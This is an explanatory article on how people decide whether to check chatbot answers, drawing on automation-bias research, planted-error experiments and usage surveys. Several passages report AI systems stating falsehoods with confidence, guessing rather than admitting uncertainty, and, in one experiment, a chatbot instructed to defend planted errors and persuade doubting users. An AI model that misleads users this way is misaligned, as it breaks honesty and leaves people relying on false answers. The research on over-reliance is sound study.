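# How users verify or accept chatbot answers, and what this means for deployment

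## What does it mean to verify or accept a chatbot's answer?

Chatbots, or chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and do written work in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of what a user types. By 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT every week, and roughly a quarter of queries sought information, according to figures in Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne's *The Decision to Verify* (2026).

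Some chatbot answers are wrong, so users have to decide whether to check them. Verification is any step a user takes to test an answer before relying on it, such as opening a source, running the code or comparing the answer with what they already know. Acceptance is using the answer without such a step. A verifier usually checks answers and an accepter usually doesn't, though it is an open question whether these are stable types or whether the same person checks on some days and not others.

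The difference between verifying and accepting an answer matters to anyone who deploys an assistant and leaves the final check to its users. The safety this adds depends on how often users check and on the catch rate, the probability that a check exposes an error when there is one.

Accepting a chatbot's answer without checking it can be reasonable. People act on timetables, dictionaries and pharmacists' advice without a second source, and they are mostly right to. They also couldn't check everything. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking.

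### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

The best-known kind of error is hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true. OpenAI attributes this to standard training and testing, which reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If "I don't know" earns no points, a model that guesses will outscore one that abstains.

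Other errors are answers that used to be correct. Yazan and colleagues' quiz asked participants which country has the most forest per head. The correct answer was Suriname when they ran the study, but by 29 November it had changed to Guyana. An assistant drawing on older text would still answer Suriname.

An assistant can also misread what the user has in mind. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). They asked each question both in full and with its key reference removed, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible reply is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for 33.7% of the incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of their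 answers to the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing reference or stated an assumption about it.

The wording of the answers gave readers little help in telling right from wrong. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so most wrong answers had no hedge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting, hedging separated right from wrong answers at 0.56. Sadi and colleagues ran these models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the error rates are a poor guide to the strongest assistants. The experiment also leaves open whether the wording of those assistants better indicates if their answers are correct.

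People are used to human experts qualifying their advice and occasionally admitting ignorance. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) points out that these signals prompt listeners to weigh the advice. Language models, by contrast, state invented facts as assertively as true ones, often with citations and a tidy structure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that users then mistake polish for reliability.

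### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Accepting or verifying a chatbot's answer does not necessarily show whether a user trusts the chatbot, because research on automation distinguishes trust from reliance. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which with a chatbot means acting on the answer.

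Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They draw on social psychology to explain why. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

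How much people say they trust a source can also differ from how much they rely on it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) considered their human teachers more credible than AI but still took their questions to AI, because it was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. In the experiment behind *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback gave ratings that partly reflected the difference in quality between advisers, but they showed no sign of relying more on the better ones. Surveys that ask people whether they trust a chatbot are therefore weak evidence of what they do with its answers.

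Over-reliance means following a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Ibrahim and colleagues define over-reliance more broadly, to include handing a model decisions that it should not make. Researchers can count cases of over-reliance under the narrower definition, but they need an answer key to do so, and much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job or how to word an apology, has none.

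### Automation bias

These ideas are older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse meant over-relying on automation. Disuse meant neglecting a helpful system, commonly because it had raised too many false alarms. Abuse meant designers and managers automating a function without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

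Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA, called one form of misuse automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the aid's bad advice without checking it against other information, or even when other information contradicts it.

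In their classic experiment, published in 1999, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, the students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight trials. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct. The aid gave no prompt for six events and a wrong prompt for six others.

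Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (about 65%), although instruments on the same screen showed they were wrong. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong directives, and 23% followed all six.

Excess trust is a poor explanation for the students' over-reliance. On average they thought the aid's directives were about 82% accurate, when the true figure was 94%, so they followed the aid despite underrating it. They made 88.67 correct responses out of 100, against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid prevented more errors on the 88 events it handled properly than it caused on the 12 where it failed. Users can therefore over-rely on an aid and still perform better with it overall. Whether that trade is acceptable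 depends on how serious the extra errors are.

Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, then said on a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency about automation affects novices and experts and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

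The analogy with chatbots is imperfect. The students in Skitka's study had a second, infallible source in view and needed only to glance at it. Chatbot users often ask because they don't know the answer, and they have to look elsewhere for evidence, so checking takes more effort. Errors of omission are also harder to spot in a chat, since nothing on the screen shows what a summary has left out.

### How researchers measure reliance

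To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they usually run a planted-error experiment, in which the assistant gives known wrong answers and the researchers count how many of them participants keep. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer beside it. Every participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned to questions at random so that the difficulty of a question would not be mistaken for over-reliance. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

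Longer tasks need a different way to score over-reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible errors, including imitations of hallucinations and outdated information, in an assistant that 77 people used for a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan. They scored over-reliance by how much of the false material remained in the final work.

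Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| All answers | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that the user rejects, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The override rate is the share of all consulted answers that the user rejects, here 8%, and half of those rejected answers were right.

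An acceptance rate of 92% shows very little on its own about how well a user tells right answers from wrong ones. If 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, a user could reach 92% by accepting 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Over-reliance, the share of wrong answers accepted, would be 80%, and under-reliance, the share of right answers rejected, would be 5%. Another user could accept all 80 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for over-reliance of 60% and under-reliance of zero. A third could accept all 20 wrong answers and only 72 right ones, for over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of 10%. The acceptance rate also changes little when the assistant gets worse. If only half of the 100 answers were right and the first user kept the same habits, acceptance would fall from 92% to 87.5%, while the number of accepted errors would rise from 16 to 40.

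The table also doesn't show how much the user checked. Assume the user rejects a wrong answer only when a check exposes it. To reject four errors, the user could have checked all 20 wrong answers and caught 20% of the errors, or checked only four and caught every one. The first user needs a better way of checking, while the second needs to check more often. It is therefore worth recording what people opened, as Yazan and colleagues did with browser data, alongside the answers.

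Users can also agree with an answer without being influenced by it. Someone who already knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, asks anyway and reads "Canberra" counts as having accepted a right answer, though the assistant changed nothing. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 dealt with this by having people decide first, then see the advice, then revise if they wished. Researchers can then count how often people who began wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who began right rejected bad advice. This design is somewhat less realistic, since most people who open a chatbot have not first committed to an answer.

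Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have neither an answer key nor a user's first decision to compare. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat records show what users say next but leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who stops replying after an answer may have accepted it or may be looking it up in another tab.

### Handing over the work or handing over the judgement

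Cognitive offloading is the use of a tool to reduce mental effort, such as writing down a phone number instead of memorising it. According to *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, people often decide whether to offload by weighing the drawbacks of doing the work in their heads against those of using the tool. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes offloading as "not harmful per se" and contrasts a learner who asks for a hint and keeps working with one who requests the complete solution.

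To verify a chatbot's answer, a person must still judge the result. Someone who splits a bill with a calculator decides what to calculate and will notice if dinner for four comes to $9,000. This is offloading. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) contrasts it with cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treats its judgement as their own. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract clause and then reads it against the deal is offloading, while someone who pastes it in unread is adopting it uncritically, even if the clause is flawless.

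Accepting an answer without checking it is not always surrender. Wharton Executive Education acknowledges that deferring may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. For example, a user who stops checking an assistant's currency conversions after comparing fifty of them with a bank's is relying on a judgment of the assistant rather than of each answer. If the fifty-first conversion is wrong, that user counts as over-reliant, and so does one who accepted it without thinking. Liu and colleagues criticize outcome measures in general because they cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

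## Do users really divide into those who check and those who do not?

Survey estimates of how many people use AI answers without checking them range from about a tenth to two thirds. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found that 11% of the chatbot users they surveyed never verify the output. They also cite a 2025 global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and an index by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

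The share of users who check chatbot answers varies from survey to survey, though it ought to be roughly the same if users came in two clear kinds. Much of the variation comes from how researchers word the question, whom they ask and how well people can describe their own habits. Yazan and colleagues recorded what people opened instead of asking them, and found a much sharper split, but this doesn't show that there are two kinds of user.

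### What people say about checking

Ryser and colleagues questioned 187 users, most of them in Germany or Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. They found that 38% said they always verify chatbot answers, 51% do so selectively and 11% never do. Someone who verifies selectively also sometimes relies on an answer without verifying it, and could truthfully say so in another survey. The selective and never-verifying respondents add up to 62%, close to the 66% in the KPMG study. The two results may therefore describe similar behaviour, with selective verifiers counted as checking or not checking depending on the question.

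The samples differ too. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and 26% of their respondents were students. These people probably check more than most users, or are more willing to say they do, since EY reports that only 27% of users in Germany regularly verify AI content.

Surveys of workers use looser words than "verify". The résumé-building company Resume Now surveyed over 1,000 employed US adults, and 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it, according to Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026). Reviewing can mean no more than reading a draft through. HCAMag's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* reports that Connext asked 1,000 people who use AI in their daily work what reliable AI looks like, and 70% chose a description that included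 human review or oversight. People can hold that opinion about how AI ought to work without reviewing anything themselves. The headline of Cawley's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (2026) was that "barely any workers" verify information from AI, which is hard to reconcile with Resume Now's result unless "verify" meant something much stricter than "review".

Other surveys measure trust, which can differ from what people do. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives are twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI, but this doesn't show whether they check it less. *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job dont trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) describes a survey in which most employees admitted that they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work, despite the widespread distrust reported in the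 headline.

Pew Research Center's survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 is one of the more careful recent ones, but none of its published questions are about checking AI answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use chatbots and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had ever read one of these summaries, so they could hardly say how often they checked them.

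Surveys of chatbot users leave out some of the most sceptical people, who avoid having to check chatbot answers by not using chatbots. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 45% of US adults who don't use chatbots gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason. These distrustful non-users make up about 23% of all US adults.

### Clicks as a sign of checking

Several surveys cover whether people say they click through to an answer's sources, which is narrower than whether they check the answer. The market researcher Ipsos surveyed a nationally representative UK sample for the AOP, an association of online publishers. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI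 Mode, Google's chat-like search. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that, across six countries, a third of people say they consistently click through from AI search answers and 28% say they rarely or never do.

Clicking a link is an imperfect sign of verification because people also click to read more. The Ipsos question covered only media links, so it missed anyone who would have gone to a government page or a textbook. People who don't click haven't necessarily accepted the answer, either. In the Ipsos study, about a third of people who completely trusted a source saw no need to click through to it, and so did about a third of those who completely distrusted it. The first group was satisfied with the answer, but some of the second may have dismissed it.

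People also seem to overstate how often they click. Search Engine Roundtable's *Survey* (2025) reports that in a survey of 1,000 US adults for the marketing agency NP Digital, 13.3% said they click from Google's AI summaries every time, 30.5% said often and 4% said never. Pew instead analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary, and in 15% of those that didn't.

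Both figures could be true. NP Digital asked about links in the summary, while the 8% refers to the ordinary results below it. The survey also counts people, whereas the browsing data count searches, many of which need no click. But 44% of people saying "often" or "every time" is still far from 8% of searches, and the browsing data deserve more weight.

### What Yazan and colleagues recorded

In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, the chatbot gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants had to wait ten seconds before moving on and afterwards had to say which option the chatbot had picked, so they could not easily miss its answer. They could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, click a "Web Search" button that opened Google results for the question, or visit other sites.

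The questions were about obscure facts, and each had a tempting wrong answer. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot's answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page (any page other than a chatbot or an AI summary) on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did on some questions but not others. On any one question, about 55% of participants opened such a page. If everyone had been equally likely to open one and had decided independently each time, only about six people would have done so on all six questions and about two on none.

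Yazan and colleagues measured how much checking depended on the person by fitting a mixed model, a regression that gives each participant and each question its own baseline. In the model, each decision whether to open a page depends on an underlying inclination plus chance. After adjusting for measured factors such as trust, the inclination had a variance of 28.5 between participants and zero between questions. This type of model fixes the variance due to chance at 3.29. Differences between people therefore accounted for 28.5 / (28.5 + 3.29), or about 90%, of the variance that remained after the adjustment.

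By the model's estimates, a participant of average inclination to check had about a 61% chance of opening a web page on a given question. The chance was over 99% for someone one standard deviation more inclined to check, and under 1% for someone one standard deviation less inclined.

The zero for questions means that no question drew noticeably more checking than another. Participants also checked right and wrong answers about equally often, so those who checked were not, on the whole, reacting to something suspicious in the wrong answers.

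### Trust, warmth and chatbot literacy

Yazan and colleagues then looked at which factors were associated with checking, agreeing and getting the answer right. They measured trust with four statements such as "AI chatbots are reliable", and chatbot literacy by asking how familiar participants were with seven terms, including "token" and "hallucination". They varied the chatbot's warmth by giving about half the participants a version that opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Both versions gave the same facts.

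The table shows changes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For trust and literacy, it compares participants one standard deviation apart.

| | Higher trust | Warm chatbot | Higher literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an ordinary web page | Odds about 15 times lower | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | Odds doubled | Odds doubled | No clear effect |
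| Answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong | Odds about 30% lower | No clear effect | Odds about 50% higher |
| Answering correctly when the chatbot was right | Odds about 70% higher | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Trust had by far the strongest link with checking. A participant with a 61% chance of opening a web page would have only about a 9% chance if their trust were one standard deviation higher. People with high trust were more likely to send the chatbot follow-up messages, so when they did seek confirmation, they tended to seek it from the chatbot itself. Trust helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and with three right answers and three wrong ones, the two effects cancelled out.

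It is less clear that trust caused the difference in checking. Yazan and colleagues describe their measure as participants' prior trust in chatbots, but they collected it after the quiz. A participant who had just looked up six answers and found several wrong would have good reason to rate chatbots as less reliable. Checking could therefore have lowered trust, which would explain some of the link.

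The evidence on warmth is stronger in this respect because the warm chatbot was assigned at random. Warmth doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer but did not change whether people checked. It also had no clear effect on accuracy. These results can both hold because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

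A simpler reading of Yazan and colleagues' results than their own is that people agree somewhat more with a friendly chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. The warm chatbot multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.1 when it was wrong and by about 1.9 when it was right. The first result narrowly reached statistical significance and the second narrowly missed it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth matters specifically when the chatbot is wrong, but the two estimates are too similar to give much reason to single out wrong answers.

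Participants with higher literacy, meaning they knew more of the terms, checked about as often as the rest and agreed with wrong answers about as often, but were more likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Yazan and colleagues suggest that literacy affects how well people judge what they find and has little to do with whether they check.

Participants also rated how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Those who thought a question was hard for it were much more likely to reject its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Rejecting right answers lowered accuracy more than rejecting wrong ones raised it, so this suspicion slightly lowered accuracy overall. As with trust, participants gave this rating afterwards, and someone who had just found a conflicting source might well have decided that the question was hard.

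### Why AI sources seemed to help and web pages did not

Participants who opened AI search summaries or other chatbots gave more correct answers. The number of ordinary web pages they opened made no difference. Yazan and colleagues take this as a sign that checking one AI tool against another could be useful.

The study's follow-up analysis gives a reason to doubt that a second AI opinion corrects errors. It separated two comparisons that the first analysis had combined. Participants who used AI sources more than other people did were more accurate. But participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used AI sources more than they usually did (estimated effect 0.00). If a second AI opinion corrected errors, accuracy should have risen on those questions. It seems more likely that people who consult several AI tools differ from the rest in some other way that makes them better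 at this kind of quiz.

Ordinary web pages may have done badly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They looked for facts on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One planted error was that Venezuela has South America's second-highest plant biodiversity, and participants could find the same ranking in Wikipedia's entry on megadiverse countries. The result shows that web search is a weak check when the web contains the same mistake as the chatbot, and it probably understates how well search catches errors that the chatbot invents.

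The chatbot still influenced participants who looked elsewhere. All but 13% opened another page or asked the chatbot something further, yet a right answer from the chatbot raised the odds of a right final answer about eightfold. Many participants said they had looked for agreement between sources. They saw the chatbot's answer first, and Yazan and colleagues suspect that finding one page that agreed with it was often enough for them to accept it.

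### Two groups or one spectrum?

A smooth range of inclinations to check can produce both the 82 people who always opened a web page and the 63 who never did, so these groups need not be two types of user. People's heights, for example, vary smoothly, yet if 199 people each try six times to reach the same high shelf, nearly all will succeed every time or fail every time. Yazan and colleagues come close to describing two types when they write that some users always fact-check and others never do.

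The mixed model assumes that people's tendency to check varies smoothly along a bell curve, with most people near the middle. Its published estimates imply that about 83 participants would open a web page on all six questions, 60 on none and 56 on some but not all. The actual numbers were 82, 63 and 54, so the model closely reproduces the split without dividing users into types. Two types of user could also produce this split, and six yes-or-no decisions per person are too few to tell which explanation is right.

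The six questions were also much alike, all hard trivia with nothing at stake beyond a small payment. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 33 described themselves as always checking, 115 said it depended and 51 didn't mention checking. Only 54 people had opened web pages for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 who said it depended must have opened them for all six questions or for none. Their descriptions of themselves may still have been accurate. Someone who checks whenever a topic is unfamiliar would check all six answers if all six topics were unfamiliar, and would look like someone who always checks.

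Consistency over six questions is also weak evidence of consistency over months. Participants finished the study in about 20 minutes on average. Someone who settles into a routine on the first question, such as clicking the search button each time, has little reason to change it by the sixth. The same person might adopt a different routine the next day, at work or on a phone.

The label "accepter" only loosely fits the 63 people who opened no ordinary web page. Going by the published percentages, about eight of them opened AI sources instead, about 29 asked the chatbot further questions, and about 26 did neither. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor check, but it is still an attempt. Even the last 26 may have compared the answers with what they already knew, which the browser extension couldn't record. It also couldn't record whether the 82 apparent verifiers read the pages they opened.

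The setting probably encouraged checking. Participants had agreed to install the extension, knew that it recorded the pages they visited, and could see a search button on every question. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the extension, and those who stayed may differ from the general public. The researchers also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, judging that they weren't making an effort. This is a sensible way to remove careless respondents, but it could also exclude people who routinely accept chatbot answers without checking. The true share of people who never check is probably higher than the experiment suggests.

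Outside the laboratory, changes in the setting have large effects. ProMarket reports that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen recruited over 1,000 people in early 2026 and used a browser extension to remove Google's AI summaries for some of them. Over two weeks, the summaries reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8%. Because the experiment was randomised, this difference was due to the summaries rather than the kind of people in each group. How much a user looks elsewhere is therefore not fixed. However, the result concerns clicks in general, and some people may still have been more inclined to click than others, with or without summaries.

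Self-reports also suggest that users don't divide into two groups. About half of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they verify selectively, and "sometimes" was the most common answer in NP Digital's survey. Some of Ryser and colleagues' respondents said they always verify, but then mentioned relying on a chatbot's summaries without question. They may have exaggerated, or they may not think of a summary as something that needs checking. Either way, they check answers for some tasks and not for others.

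The division into two groups therefore describes how most people behaved in one sitting, with one kind of question. Good evidence shows that people differ widely in how inclined they are to check, and the differences in Yazan and colleagues' data are far too large to be chance. But little evidence shows that users fall into two separate kinds, or that someone who checks trivia would also check a contract or a medical answer. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people for weeks, across tasks with different stakes, and see whether those who check the most on one task also check the most on the others.

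## What behaviour distinguishes verifiers from accepters?

People who keep few of a chatbot's errors tend to read the task before the answer and to rework whatever they paste. People who keep many errors paste often, in long blocks, and change little. The main evidence is the planted-error experiment by Liu and colleagues, who recorded what their 77 participants clicked, scrolled and pasted. None of the signs they found is reliable enough to classify individual users as verifiers or accepters. Some people questioned the chatbot, which looks like checking, but went on to keep its errors.

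### From clicks to patterns

The participants, recruited at two universities, did three 15-minute tasks, each with a different way to judge the chatbot's answers. In the quiz, they ranked 15 items by importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without, and could rely only on their general knowledge. They also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing and could compare the chatbot's version with the article, but could not research it online. In the third task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen and could search the web.

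Liu and colleagues had the chatbot give a wrong ranking in the quiz. They also planted errors for the chatbot to introduce in the other tasks, 11 in the summary and 20 in the trip, such as false admission prices, and instructed it to defend them if anyone objected. They measured over-reliance in the summary and trip tasks by the errors left in the finished work. In the quiz, they measured it by how much further a participant's ranking was from the experts' with the chatbot than without it.

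A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting, deleting and pauses of more than three seconds. After discarding incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the summary and 60 for the trip. They turned these logs into patterns in five steps:

1. They merged tiny events into larger ones, so that a run of small cursor movements became a single movement. They then described each event with 37 numbers, covering its type, its time, the page it happened on and details such as the length of pasted text.
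2. They cut each log into overlapping windows of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. Every window received its participant's over-reliance score for the whole task.
3. They trained an encoder, a model that compresses a window into 64 numbers from which a second model can rebuild the original actions. Windows with similar actions get similar numbers. Each task and window length had its own encoder, which made 18.
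4. A clustering program grouped windows whose numbers were close together. Across the 18 encoders this produced 154 clusters.
5. They compared each cluster with data they had held back, and kept the 54 whose over-reliance scores were about the same there. In 18 of these, over-reliance was significantly higher or lower than in the rest of the data.

The researchers then read the most typical windows in these clusters by hand and compared them with what participants had written about their strategies.

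Of the 54 clusters of recurring behaviour, 36 had no significant link with over-reliance. The second step also limits what the other 18 can show, because a minute of careful reading still counted as high over-reliance if the person then pasted in ten errors. The patterns therefore link a way of working to the final result, not to the moment when someone accepted an error. One participant could supply about 840 overlapping one-minute windows per task, so even a large cluster may come from a handful of people.

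### How people handled the answers

In the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often taking a whole paragraph at a time without changing it. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes typed or deleted something afterwards. Liu and colleagues give the number of people in these clusters as 32 in one part of the paper and 36 in another.

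Some of this link comes from the scoring. The researchers divided the errors in each itinerary by all 20 planted errors, including any that the participant never saw. Someone who took less from the chatbot would therefore tend to get a lower score even if they checked nothing.

Some participants read the task first, scrolling through the page with pauses before they turned to the chatbot. This typically happened about 16 or 17 seconds into the task. The pattern appeared among 22 people in the summary task and 11 to 13 in the trip task, and never in a cluster with high over-reliance. It wasn't always linked to low over-reliance, though, because some of the shorter windows in the summary task showed no significant link either way.

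Reading the task gives people something to check an answer against, though it isn't itself a check. One participant with low over-reliance reported having "a rough outline in my mind", and another first imagined walking around Copenhagen.

In the quiz, seven people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each ranking. They scrolled its list, clicked one ranking on the answer sheet, and returned for the next, switching three or four times in ten seconds. Seventeen people with low over-reliance read the chatbot's answer and then filled in several rankings without returning to it. One of them had asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and how each item might be useful there, then worked out the order alone.

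**Editing in blocks or in detail.** In the summary task, people with high over-reliance scrolled quickly to an obvious place, such as the start of the article or the answer box, and copied or pasted a long passage. One described giving the chatbot's summary "a rough review" before using it. People with low over-reliance clicked on particular spots to make small changes, or wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences.

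Participants did all of this under time pressure. Liu and colleagues made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and they acknowledge that participants may have pasted quickly to manage their time. They also had too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance, so their suggestions for interfaces that respond to these behaviours, for example by highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes repeatedly, are untested.

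Later work suggests that pasting text is, by itself, a weak sign of how closely someone has read it. Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *TraceMind*, had 62 people write an announcement or a roommate advert with a chatbot, then gave them multiple-choice questions about what their own drafts said. Participants answered 74% of 1,187 questions correctly. They did about equally well on details copied word for word from the chatbot (73.7%) and details that had been reworded (74.5%). Accuracy varied more with how often they later edited a detail, from 67.7% for details they never edited to 76.3% for those they edited once and 79.4% for those they revised repeatedly.

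Mei and colleagues built a model that uses mouse and keyboard records to predict which details of their text people had taken in and which they had missed. It scored 0.81 (chance is 0.5) on people whose data it had not been trained on. The model does not predict whether people have checked the text, and someone can remember a false admission price perfectly and still believe it. Knowing what a draft says is at best a precondition for catching its errors, and 36 of the 62 participants were confident of at least one wrong answer about their own draft.

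### Questioning the chatbot and being talked round

The most surprising pattern Liu and colleagues found was in the quiz, where nine people with high over-reliance paused for a long time on the task page, then went to the chatbot and typed, deleted and retyped a message. Their messages show they had noticed something odd. One asked why salt tablets were useful, and another objected, "But there is no air on the moon?"

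The doubters had good reason to question these rankings. Experts rank salt tablets last of the 15 items in the desert, but the planted ranking put them eighth. Experts also rank matches last on the moon, because nothing burns there without air, but the planted ranking put them third. The chatbot gave a justification, though, and at least some of the doubters accepted it. One participant described arguing with the chatbot about their disagreements, "and it convinced me."

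Liu and colleagues explain this with a distinction from psychology between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. The participants monitored their thinking, in that they sensed something was wrong, but they didn't control it by consulting an outside source. This explanation is a little unfair to them, because the quiz was designed to be done without outside information. They could only rely on their own knowledge or ask the chatbot again, which had been instructed to mislead them.

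The result still matters outside the laboratory, because asking the chatbot is the easiest way to follow up a doubt. In Yazan and colleagues' quiz, people with high trust were more likely to follow up this way. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend its errors, but its response to a challenge is still a poor guide to whether the original answer was right. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes stick to a wrong answer when challenged and sometimes abandon a right one.

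The kind of question people ask a chatbot may matter more than whether they ask one. The participant who asked about conditions on the moon got information they could use to make their own ranking, while those who asked the chatbot to justify its ranking got an argument for it. This comparison is based on very few people, and Liu and colleagues did not test it.

### What people type in real conversations

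Laboratory tasks show what people do when researchers set the work and the time limit. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, covers ordinary use. A Claude model labelled 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, all with several exchanges, for 11 behaviours that Anthropic regards as signs of skilled use. The full list has 24 behaviours, but the other 13, such as being honest about AI's part in a piece of work, happen outside the chat.

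The most common behaviour was iteration, or building on earlier replies to refine the work, which appeared in 85.7% of conversations. Behaviours closer to verification were much rarer. Users pointed out that Claude might be missing context in 20.3% of conversations, questioned its reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%.

Users questioned Claude's reasoning more often when they iterated, in 17.9% of conversations with iteration and 3.2% of those without. Most conversations with iteration still contained no such questioning. Anthropic advises users to stay in the conversation and push back, but acknowledges that the link between iteration and questioning is only a correlation. A difficult task could prompt both behaviours, and a longer conversation gives more opportunities for each.

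Asking a chatbot to revise an answer is also a poor substitute for checking it, because a user can ask for a shorter or friendlier version without asking whether it is true. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users. Those who asked for improvements more often tended to be more satisfied with the chatbot (a correlation of 0.48), while double-checking was more weakly linked to satisfaction (0.21). The survey relied on self-reports and measured each habit with a single question.

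The same separation appears in Anthropic's data when Claude produces an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. About 12% of the conversations included one.

| Behaviour | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Iterates and refines | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Specifies the format | 42.8% | 28.3% |
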